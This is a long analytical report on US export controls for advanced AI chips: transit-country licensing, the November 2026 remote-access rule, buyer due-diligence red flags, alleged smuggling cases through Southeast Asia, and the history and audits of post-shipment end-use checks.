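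The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems never to have put any country into Country Group C. In June 2007 it proposed a narrower tool, licence requirements for particular foreign parties, to avoid burdening "entire destinations" (BIS, 2007). It used this approach in 2008 against Mayrow, the Dubai electronics trader, by adding the network's members to the Entity List.

Congress revived the idea of a country list in its Iran sanctions act of 2010. Under the U.S. Code (2019), the president "shall designate" a country whose government allows substantial diversion of sensitive goods to Iran, but this duty arises only once the president has decided that the government is allowing it. Exports of listed goods to that country would then need a licence, which officials would refuse by default. The president could delay the licence requirement for 12 months if the government was building up its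 controls and intercepting goods.

Presidents appear not to have used this power. Iran Watch's *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production* still describes it as available to the administration and suggests using it against China, because dual-use goods now reach Iran through China and Hong Kong. A threat to designate China is hard to believe, because carrying it out would disrupt far more trade than designating the Emirates, which itself would have hurt an ally.

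### Malaysia's act of 2010

Malaysian police found in 2004 that the company Scope had broken no law by making centrifuge parts for Libya. The Strategic Trade Act of 2010 filled that gap by requiring permits for listed goods that leave Malaysia or pass through it. American pressure and embarrassment over the Khan affair probably both contributed to the Act's passage.

The act's reliance on a list limited its reach. Fifteen years after it passed, AI chips were still not on the list. In July 2025 the trade ministry used a separate notice to require a permit for exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance American AI chips, with 30 days' warning. Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025) reports that the ministry described this as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list.

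A smuggler is unlikely to give 30 days' notice, so the permit rule may catch few shipments by itself. But it makes an undeclared onward shipment an offence in Malaysia, which gives local police a reason to act without having to enforce American law. There is little public record of prosecutions under the 2010 act, so it is hard to tell how often the authorities use it.

In both Malaysia and the Emirates, the change in the law is easier to document than its effect. A government can pass a statute in a few months at little cost and show it to Washington immediately, but enforcement needs trained officers and annual funding, and it drives away paying customers.

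### From 43 countries to almost all of them

BIS extended its AI chip controls beyond China in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* counts 43 countries where buyers now needed a licence, and links the change to concern about transshipment. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among them, so the list left major routes open. If the allegations are true, Lui's Malaysian order came about three months later, and the Super Micro defendants sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a Southeast Asian company over the next two years. Both schemes may have begun before October 2023, so they don't prove that the new controls pushed the trade into Southeast Asia.

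BIS also tried a version of the old reward. From October 2024 it offered preapproved data centres a quicker way to obtain chips, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. To qualify, operators had to pass a detailed review, and the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further. Issued in January 2025, it set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips and sorted countries into tiers, with the easiest terms for close allies. It also controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of some advanced AI models. The rule would have left diverters few countries that could import large numbers of chips without scrutiny.

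Companies and partner governments protested. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure for the next eighteen months which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, along with the scheme for preapproved data centres. Nobody knows how well near-universal licensing would have prevented diversion, because the United States never enforced it.

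### The rule of 19 November 2026

The replacement rule names countries again. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Together with the older controls, the rule leaves restrictions that vary from country to country.

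| Destination or buyer | Licence needed? | BIS's approach to applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies headquartered there | Yes | Presumes refusal, except for some less powerful chips for China and Macau |
| Most other countries on the restored 2023 list, and the United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for certain preapproved parties in the Emirates | Presumes approval |
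| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes | Decides case by case |
| US-headquartered users in those five countries | No, if the exporter files monthly reports | None needed |
| Other countries | Generally not, unless the chips will serve restricted companies remotely on a large scale | Decides remote-access cases individually |

The Emirates, Early's leading example of a profitable ally, now have better terms than Singapore because of a separate July 2026 rule on "Enhanced Favorable Treatment", described in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The ranking therefore probably reflects diplomatic bargains as well as the risk of diversion.

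The rule helps enforcers most with the first leg of the journey. Before it, an exporter could lawfully send servers to Malaysia unless he knew or should have known that they were going on to China, and prosecutors had to prove what he knew. Now an unlicensed shipment to a Malaysian company is itself a violation. The licence requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, so a local distributor can't freely resell the servers to a neighbour. However, a licence does not guarantee that the buyer has told the truth.

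The exclusion for American users exempts US cloud companies with data centres in the region. Exporters supplying them must report each month who received the chips, who ultimately owns the recipients, and how many chips were sent and where. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report is due by the first business day of the following month. BIS will have a record of these sales but usually won't be able to stop one in advance, so the exclusion relies on the American company being the real user.

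The rule keeps some of the older inducements. When BIS reviews an application, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. A government that inspects data centres and prosecutes smugglers could therefore win quicker approvals for its companies. Unlike section 5(k), though, the rule does not seem to define a standard that a country could meet to regain licence-free trade.

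It also contains threats. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that Commerce may also respond with import restrictions when governments tolerate evasion. These could badly hurt an exporting economy like Malaysia's, but as with the 2010 Iran act, officials may be reluctant to use the penalty because it is so large.

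### Computing power rented from abroad

Until November, it was generally legal for Chinese companies to rent time on servers in Malaysia. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an arms embargo.

The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that TechCrunch reported.

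That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. They would need roughly a megawatt of power, excluding cooling, and would cost about $27 million at the price Lui allegedly paid. With Nvidia's newer B200s, about 330 chips would reach the threshold. A Chinese company can still rent a useful amount of computing power below the threshold, but not enough to train a leading AI model quickly.

The rule counts capacity across data centres that share resources or workloads, so an operator can't escape the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. It also covers intermediaries, including a company outside China that rents the servers to train a model for a Chinese customer. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays.

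The control still applies after delivery. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and later offers them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it must then get a licence. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, so the rule may be challenged in court.

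This part of the rule will be harder to enforce than controls on shipments, because a data centre can change customers without anything crossing a border. The evidence is in the operator's contracts and computer logs. It could also increase physical diversion, because some Chinese companies that could lawfully rent American chips in Malaysia may now pay smugglers instead.

### What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have done

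Singapore's government says it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it does act against businesses that use Singapore to evade those controls or that break Singapore's own laws. In February 2025, its police and customs service opened an investigation into several companies, including the data-centre firm Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. The US government has reportedly considered putting Megaspeed on the Entity List.

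Investigating false statements suits a country in this position because prosecutors can charge a buyer with deceiving a supplier about the final user without commenting on American policy towards China. The approach also works when the servers never enter Singapore. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the others go straight to their final destinations without entering Singapore.

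The 22 per cent therefore mostly reflects where companies buy, and is a poor measure of diversion through Singapore's port. This also limits what a licence requirement for Singapore can achieve, because the requirement depends on where the chips are sent rather than where they are bought. Wong expected some loss of transshipment business but thought it manageable. He was more concerned about local companies' access to the chips they need, and offered to help American officials check how data centres use them. Singapore promotes itself as a trusted place to do business, so it has a commercial reason to cooperate as long as the trade it loses is small.

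Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, some of it from operators that serve Chinese customers. In 2025 it began investigating whether a shipment of servers linked to a fraud case in Singapore had broken Malaysian law. After the November rule, its trade minister told operators to comply, and he has said they will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If the disclosures are accurate, officials could compare the two figures to look for imported chips that are not in use.

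None of these steps is a conviction. If the email that prosecutors cite in the Lui case is genuine, at least one Malaysian official had reason to suspect diversion well over a year before the permit rule. Malaysia may have lacked a suitable law at the time or been reluctant to discourage investors.

Taiwan has come closest to prosecuting the diversion itself, by indicting nine people over Nvidia's B300 chips. It builds many of the servers at issue and depends on American support against China, so it would lose more than most countries if Washington began to distrust it. The November rule treats Taiwan as a partner. Taiwanese chip designers can qualify as "authorized", a status Israeli companies cannot get, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

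### Moving routes, honest buyers and Chinese suppliers

Critics of naming transit countries say that diverters will switch to others, and there is some historical evidence for this. Goods for Iran now arrive through China and Hong Kong, and the European Union has had similar trouble with goods re-exported to Russia. Stricter controls can also make evasion more profitable. Early found that the odds of a sanctions buster emerging were 2.68 times as high under sanctions covering imports, exports and finance together as under less complete ones.

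Moving a route still takes time and money. Dubai's network of traders, bankers and shippers took decades to build. A pass-through buyer of AI servers needs a believable data centre, or at least papers for one, and an order for a thousand servers attracts attention in a country with little spare electricity. The power to add countries helps only if BIS notices the new route quickly. BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia just over four years after it first imposed the chip controls on China.

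Controlling a transit country harms honest buyers immediately. The German investor site's article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that some Malaysian data-centre shares fell by more than 10 per cent on the day after the rule became public. A local operator must now wait for a licence, while an American competitor in the same town can import the same servers by filing a monthly report. That gives customers a reason to choose the American company even if the local one has never diverted anything. Faster licensing decisions for operators that accept inspections would reduce the harm, but BIS has just abolished the programme that came closest to providing them.

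Such resentment can also weaken enforcement. In 1986 the National Academies' delegations heard strong opposition to American re-export controls in every country they visited, including Malaysia and Singapore. The panel warned that companies and officials who reject a control may stop complying with it, and that restrictions among friendly countries could drive technology business to places with weaker controls.

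Today's version of that warning is usually that buyers in Southeast Asia will turn to Chinese chips. The diversion cases are evidence against this for now, because some Chinese companies allegedly pay smugglers for Nvidia chips even though they can buy Chinese ones without a licence. A Malaysian operator that can get American chips after a few weeks' delay has little reason to switch. But it might if licences take many months or Chinese chips improve enough, and a data centre built around Chinese equipment would be outside American control altogether.

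## Checking the buyer before the sale

Until the November 2026 rule, only the seller, and sometimes the chip's designer, could question most orders from Thailand or Malaysia for AI servers before they shipped. Officials now review licence applications, but they will still depend heavily on what the seller has found out about the customer.

### When a doubt becomes knowledge

American law lets a seller rely on a buyer's word unless something looks wrong or a specific rule requires more. BIS explains this in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, usually called the "know your customer" guidance. A seller must ask questions when there is a red flag, meaning any abnormal circumstance suggesting that the goods may be going to the wrong user, use or country. BIS lists 29 examples. The older ones could apply to almost any product: the buyer has little business background, turns down routine installation,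 or names a freight forwarder as the final destination.

A seller that sees a red flag must ask about it and then reconsider the whole transaction. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they don't, the seller should either drop the sale or send BIS everything it knows, normally as a licence application, and wait. A seller that ships with its doubts unresolved risks being found to have had "knowledge" in the legal sense, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. No single piece of evidence marks the point where doubt becomes knowledge.

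BIS also forbids what it calls self-blinding. A company may not tell its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning where the goods are going. If a company has a policy of avoiding bad news, BIS usually counts it against the company when deciding on a penalty. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as the company's knowledge, so a salesman's doubts need to reach someone senior enough to stop the order.

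Exporters have faced the "high probability" test since 1996. American companies whose foreign agents might pay bribes have faced the same test since 1988, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. In both cases, a company can profit from an intermediary's crime while taking care not to learn about it.

In October 2004 BIS proposed a rule that would have given careful exporters a safe harbour and removed the statement that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". That statement is still in the guidance, so a seller that follows every step has a good defence but probably no guarantee of protection.

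### Warning signs for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists eleven further warning signs specific to AI chips. Several concern the customer's address, which may be a private home, a virtual office or a shipping company, or may match that of a party on a US government restricted list. Others concern the customer's identity, such as when it has almost no presence online, its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language, or it won't disclose where its parent company is based.

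Another warning sign is a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. This is probably the most useful sign for large orders, because a buyer can quickly put up a website but would need forged contracts or a cooperative landlord to fake several megawatts of electricity supply. BIS recommends that sellers get the data centre's confirmation in writing and, as a best practice, visit the site or have an independent auditor check it.

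BIS also suggests asking new customers for a signed end-user certificate. The certificate should name every party to the deal, give the delivery and installation addresses, and state whether the customer will use, stock or resell the goods, or rent out their computing power. A customer that rents out computing power should also confirm that it isn't training AI models for companies based in China. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives sellers a stronger reason to ask who a data centre's customers are.

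Two of the eleven signs are much less helpful because together they cover almost every growing AI company in the world. One is that the customer received no advanced AI chips before the controls began in October 2022. The other is that it did receive some, but its purchases have risen significantly since then. ChatGPT came out the month after the controls began and demand for these chips soared, so a seller that took both signs seriously would have to question nearly all its customers.

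### Chinese owners and chains of resellers

The status of the 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies became unclear in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new section of the regulations on worldwide licensing. When BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that the requirement still applied.

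NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* raised the possibility that unknown numbers of Nvidia's best chips had been reaching Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries for almost a year. A BIS spokesperson quoted by Tolomia (2026) said the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023. If so, any unlicensed sales of this kind were already unlawful. BIS nevertheless told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

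A manufacturer has less responsibility when a reseller stands between it and the user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that it intends to divert them. There are only a few large distributors, but they work with many small resellers around the world.

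BIS can act alone to impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller that diverts the goods, but a criminal case requires an arrest and usually an extradition, and the sales records are in another country. The small firms that know most about the final buyer are therefore the hardest for the United States to reach.

The ban on self-blinding closes only part of this gap. It forbids a manufacturer from shutting out information that would normally reach it, but doesn't clearly require it to ask a distributor for customer names it has never asked for. Under a newer red flag, the seller must also resolve any uncertainty about the final owner before selling a distributor equipment that the distributor would never use itself, particularly advanced computing goods. But BIS's suggested certificate also lets a customer answer that it is buying for stock, in which case there may be no final owner to name.

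### An order for 750 servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China through Thailand. The charges are allegations, and the seller never shipped the servers. English ran an equipment reseller in Georgia and Kelly a consultancy in New York. Zheng's Hong Kong company supposedly sold fitness electronics. Prosecutors didn't name the seller, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies it as probably Super Micro, based on the model number on a purchase order. Super Micro is not accused of wrongdoing.

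In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going there. BIS allows a seller to rely on such a statement when nothing looks wrong, so the seller could move on to the next step. But the statement came from a middleman in Georgia, and an order this large justified a call to Thailand. The seller could also have asked which building would power the 600 servers, which would have needed roughly 6 megawatts before cooling.

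A purchase order dated 29 December covered 232 servers for $61.8 million, probably a first instalment. The price, about $266,000 a server, was close to what Greg Lui allegedly paid in California, so it was no reason for suspicion.

In January 2024 English paid the seller more than $20 million, which showed that somebody was serious about the order. The payment was a reason to ask where a Georgia reseller had found the money, but not to refuse the sale, because a deposit of about a third would be unremarkable for a purchase order of that size.

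The strongest warning came later that month, while English and the seller were discussing an upcoming compliance review. English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. On 26 January the seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients. The seller added that American companies were "restricted from selling to businesses or end users headquartered in China".

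That reply raised the right concerns. The supposed user was absent from a discussion of its own purchase, and a man with no obvious need for AI servers had taken its place. If Zheng's company was the real buyer, the sale required a licence even if the servers stayed in Thailand. The email didn't prove that the servers were going to China, since Zheng might have been an adviser or an investor, but it justified halting the order until the Thai company explained itself.

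In early February the chip designer, evidently Nvidia, tried to verify the Thai user and failed. Its staff told the seller they were suspicious, and the seller put the order on hold and refunded the deposit. Shipping after that would have been very risky, because the inquiry into the red flags had not resolved them.

English came back in April with an order for 500 more servers. He signed another certificate, this time naming a different Thai company as the end user, but this sale also failed. After what had happened in February, a new company name from the same middleman was a reason to refuse the order unless that company could independently prove its identity.

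The seller could not see the most damaging evidence, which was in a group chat called "GPU Partnership". In June 2023 Kelly allegedly wrote there that a supplier needed more details about English's company, customers and revenue, and English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message inviting others to act as a "pass through partner for customers in China", and Zheng told him to remove every mention of China. American officers found the chat on Kelly's phone after stopping him at Newark airport in February 2026, two years after the first order collapsed.

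An Nvidia spokesperson said the complaint showed that "our due diligence process works well" (Lucas 2026, *‘Do Not Mention China’*). That is fair for these two orders, but English himself introduced Zheng, which made the seller's job easier. If English had copied in a Thai accomplice with a company email address instead, the seller would have had fewer warning signs before Nvidia's check. The seller had also accepted $20 million before the compliance review.

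A suspicious buyer refused by one seller can try another. The guidance lets a seller drop the deal without telling BIS, so the next seller may not know about the earlier refusal. In this case BIS did find out, though accounts differ on how. CRN describes an anonymous email in early 2024 with screenshots of the correspondence, while Lucas writes that Nvidia and Super Micro alerted the authorities. Both could be true if the sender worked for one of the companies.

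### The customer's address and the payer

In August 2025 prosecutors charged the two owners of ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, with exporting AI chips to China without licences since October 2022. The Department of Justice said the company was founded shortly after the licence requirement began, which is one reason BIS now tells sellers to check a new customer's date of incorporation.

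ALX allegedly bought more than 200 Nvidia H100 chips from Super Micro, declaring that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. A 2023 invoice for $28,453,855 named a customer in Singapore. According to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China*, American export control officers in Singapore couldn't confirm that the shipment had arrived and found no such company at the listed address. The invoice is far larger than the roughly $7 million that 200 H100s would have cost at the price Lui allegedly paid. It may have covered other goods, or "chips" may mean servers.

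The officers checked the address after the sale, but a seller that knows the customer's name can do so beforehand by looking the company up in the local business register and sending somebody to the building. This costs very little compared with a $28 million invoice. It would catch only a fictitious or absent customer, not a pass-through buyer with a real office.

The payments were also suspicious. TechCentral.ie's *Two accused of illegally exporting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2025) reports that more than 20 shipments went to shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, while the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China. A parent company or a lender may legitimately pay for someone else's servers, but the seller should then ask who is paying and why. If the payer is a Chinese parent company, the seller probably needs a licence.

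Super Micro might not have been able to make this check, however, because the foreign money went to ALX, a Californian company, which then paid Super Micro itself. ALX's bank had a better view of the payments, and the freight companies knew where the crates were going.

A guilty plea in Los Angeles probably came from this case. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reported in January that a Chinese national had admitted conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars".

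### False alarms, false papers and hidden owners

Most buyers who trigger a warning sign are probably honest. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of every 1,000 orders are meant for diversion, and that a seller's checks flag 16 of them along with one in ten of the honest orders. Of the 114 flagged orders, 98 would be honest. False alarms will outnumber real ones whenever diverters are rare and the signs are fairly common among honest buyers. A red flag is therefore a good reason to question the buyer, but not to refuse the sale outright. New companies in Southeast Asia bear most of the burden of false alarms, because even honest ones have short histories and modest websites.

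The seller also has to ask questions whose answers may cost it money. This mattered less than usual in early 2024, because H100 servers were scarce and a seller that refused one customer could sell to another. A seller with unsold stock would be under more pressure to accept a weak explanation. Resellers do stand to lose if a supplier cuts them off. English allegedly told his partners in messages that he couldn't risk his relationship with the manufacturer, and asked for written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. But the messages also suggest that a reseller may want the assurance mainly to protect itself.

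Much of what a seller learns about a buyer comes from the buyer. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that an end-use certificate is only the buyer's description of itself, so a diverter will simply lie on it. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth individual charged in relation to the case involving fraud* (2026), prosecutors allege that executives of Aperia International conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell's Singapore branch, falsely, that Aperia would be the end user of its servers. A signed certificate does little to prevent a sale, though it may help prosecutors afterwards.

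Hidden ownership is harder to detect than a false address, since the company exists and its registration papers may be correct. A Chinese parent may hold the shares through several other companies or through a friendly individual. In September 2025 BIS added a red flag for buyers with an owner on the Entity List. A seller that knew of such an owner had to determine the size of its stake. If the seller couldn't, it needed a licence where the restrictions on that owner required one. BIS suspended the requirement that November, along with its rule on listed companies' affiliates.

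### Ownership screening and private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks for high-risk sales. The seller would collect the names of the buyer's owners, directors and parent companies, and use commercial software to search corporate records for any links they have to restricted parties. The seller would then upload a signed report to BIS, whose computers would compare such reports with licences and shipping records to find customers that nobody had checked.

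Avellar and Grunewald rate this screening as moderately effective, meaning a sophisticated buyer could still evade it. They give a low rating to checking whether an order suits the customer's line of business, because a diverter can set up or buy a company in the right business. They based these ratings on judgement rather than a test. Ownership software has little data to draw on where company registers are incomplete or closed to the public, and a clean result describes the buyer only on the day of the search.

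In a more ambitious proposal, Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* suggests that importers of certain goods should have to hire a private auditing firm accredited by BIS. The firm would inspect data centres at random under a BIS-approved plan and report signs of diversion. BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of a licence, or waive the licence requirement for buyers who hired one. Before shipping, a seller could ask for proof of an audit contract, which would be harder to fake than a certificate because the auditor could confirm it.

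Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. If inspectors choose sites at random and never miss a diversion, that is enough for about 150 sites of equal size, each with six or seven thousand chips. The plan visits larger sites more often, so the chance of detecting a diversion from a small site would be much lower than average.

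The audits would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005 per cent of the chips' price. That is roughly $3,000 an inspection, which looks low for a technical visit abroad, although Grunewald considers it an upper bound. Even at ten times the cost, the audits would add only about $25 a year to a $50,000 chip. BIS would need an estimated 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme.

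The stronger objection is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports its clients may lose business to a more lenient one, and a diverter will look for the most lenient auditor it can find. Prosecutors describe a "friendly" auditor in the case against Super Micro's co-founder, which suggests this worry is realistic. BIS could penalise an auditor that didn't carry out its approved plan, but an auditor can make every scheduled visit and still not look very hard. BIS would have to reinspect some sites itself, without warning, to detect this, and withdraw accreditation from auditors that had missed something obvious.

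## Inspecting the goods after delivery

A buyer can answer all of a seller's questions satisfactorily and still ship the servers elsewhere a month later, so someone has to check where the goods are after delivery. The Western allies first relied on certificates from the importing country for this, and BIS now relies mostly on visits.

### Certificates from the importing state

CoCom's members asked the buyer's government to vouch for a sale. The buyer obtained an import certificate, usually with a pledge not to send the goods on to a forbidden country, and the exporter used it to support a licence application. Officials in the importing country could later issue a delivery verification to confirm that the goods had arrived. The National Academies listed both documents among the ways members tested whether a foreign customer was reliable.

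The papers showed that the importing government knew about the order and that the goods had entered its territory. They also gave that government a reason to act if the importer broke its pledge, without the United States having to claim authority over the re-export. But a delivery verification did not show where the goods went after they arrived. A certificate that Scope's centrifuge parts had reached Dubai would have been accurate, even though the parts then went on towards Libya.

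The system also depended on the exporter applying for a licence. Werner Bruchhausen's Californian companies never did, so nobody had reason to ask West German officials for a certificate.

### Computers in Changsha and Arzamas-16

The closest precedent for inspecting AI chips comes from the 1990s. In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licences for most exports of high-performance computers to civilian users. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how officials sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier contained 50 countries of military or proliferation concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a customer in these countries without a licence if they judged the customer to be civilian.

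By 1997, a Sun Microsystems computer sold through a Hong Kong dealer for supposedly civilian research had ended up at a military institute in Changsha, in southern China. IBM computers had also reached Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to exporting them illegally. The Sun case is the better example of diversion, because a visit to the declared user would probably have shown that the computer was missing. IBM's main failure was misjudging its customer before the sale.

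Congress responded with a provision in the defence authorisation act of November 1997. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling such a computer to a third-tier country, and if any of five government agencies objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The act also required the department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to those countries, whether or not it had needed a licence, but set no deadline for the visits.

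Companies exported 390 of these computers in the first year, and GAO found that officials had completed visits to 104 of them.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Visits not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 | 26 |
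| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

Outside China, officials had visited just over half the computers, and most of the remaining visits were planned or awaiting action at an embassy. China, citing sovereignty, allowed no visits until June 1998, which ruled out visits to 105 of the computers. That month its trade ministry agreed to allow some, but the arrangement was not legally binding. It did not cover another 82 computers because their exporters had not obtained a Chinese end-user certificate, which American rules did not require until February 1999. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox that investigated China's acquisition of American technology also objected that Chinese officials would control the visits.

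The Commerce Department told Congress that all 104 completed visits had been favourable. The total did not include another visit, which had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, because the department had not yet completed that check. The department opened an investigation.

Officials usually travelled in pairs for two or three weeks at a time. They recorded the computer's serial number and whether anyone had upgraded it. They asked who could use it remotely and looked for signs of military ownership or of security too strict for an ordinary business. If the owner had resold the machine, they noted the new address.

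These checks could not show what the computer was used for when the officials were away. A university can run a weather model during a visit and a weapons simulation the following week. GAO said in May 2000, in testimony held by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, that visits could detect and deter the physical diversion of a computer but did not verify its use. This limitation matters less for AI chips in a pass-through buyer's warehouse, because the main question is whether they are still there.

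The Commerce Department warned that the required visits would soon become impossible as computers became faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department could not say when that would happen, or name any other check it had given up to make the visits. But the warning was reasonable, because the threshold for visits stayed at 2,000 MTOPS and so covered a growing number of ordinary machines each year. The government announced in July 1999 that it would raise only the threshold for notifying sales, to 6,500 MTOPS.

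The notifications ended in March 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. The duty to visit was harder to remove because it was in the statute. In the mid-2000s, the Congressional Research Service was still discussing possible repeal of the act's computer controls in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. By then GAO had examined visits for dual-use goods in general, and in the title of its January 2004 report it described them as giving only "limited assurance" of proper use.

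### An end-use check today

BIS still makes these visits, which it calls post-shipment verifications. Together with visits made before a licence is issued, they are known as end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, divides a check into five steps:

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a risky shipment or buyer, and a supervisor approves the choice.
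2. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit with the US embassy.
3. An export control officer, who is usually posted abroad, or another BIS agent visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the results and recommends a rating, which a supervisor confirms or changes.
5. If the result is unsatisfactory, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list and starts any further action.

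A "favourable" rating means the user is complying with the licence and the regulations. An "unfavourable" rating means there are signs of a breach, such as diversion, and should lead to an investigation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the officer couldn't find the company or it refused to cooperate. BIS may then put the company on its public Unverified List, which brings tighter restrictions on future shipments. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* warns exporters that a failed check can limit their own ability to ship, so they have a reason to persuade customers to cooperate.

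In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus. It was already refusing licences for high-risk goods going directly to those countries, so its specialists concentrated on shipments that might reach them through other countries. BIS rated 544 checks favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. About one in five failed to clear the buyer, which suggests that the visits were worth making. Most of those were unverified, and a company that an officer can't find may be more suspicious than one with a missing machine.

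BIS often failed to follow up on unverified cases. In one case, a company named as the final recipient in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer BIS's request for a visit. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover. Of the 94 unverified cases, 15 never led to an entry on the internal watch list. Specialists made another 19 entries only after the auditors asked about the cases. One entry came 706 days after BIS closed the check.

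The choice of targets was also haphazard. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about BIS's main targeting guide or did not use it. One searched the previous 12 months of shipments, while another searched the previous five years. Supporting records were missing from the central system for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined in detail. For seven of these, specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. A supervisor confirming a rating might therefore see only a summary, without the photographs that could show something odd.

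A month later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found similar problems with checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS had approved 642 post-shipment verifications there over five years. It never carried out 23, and left another 76 open beyond its own deadlines, half of those for more than a year. Managers learned of this from the auditors. Specialists had also left the Chinese parties off the watch list after 13 unsatisfactory checks, so a new licence application from one of them might not have received extra attention.

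The same audit compares the 642 checks with 9.35 million exports, or about one check for every 14,600. That makes the coverage look worse than it was, because most of those exports were probably ordinary goods that nobody would want to inspect. The number of controlled shipments would be a fairer comparison. The auditors' complaint about follow-up is still valid, because BIS had already decided that these particular shipments deserved a visit.

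### The dummy servers

Inspectors can also go to the right address, find the expected number of machines and still reach the wrong conclusion. According to the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder and two other men, the defendants tried to arrange this at warehouses rented by Company-1, the pass-through buyer in Southeast Asia.

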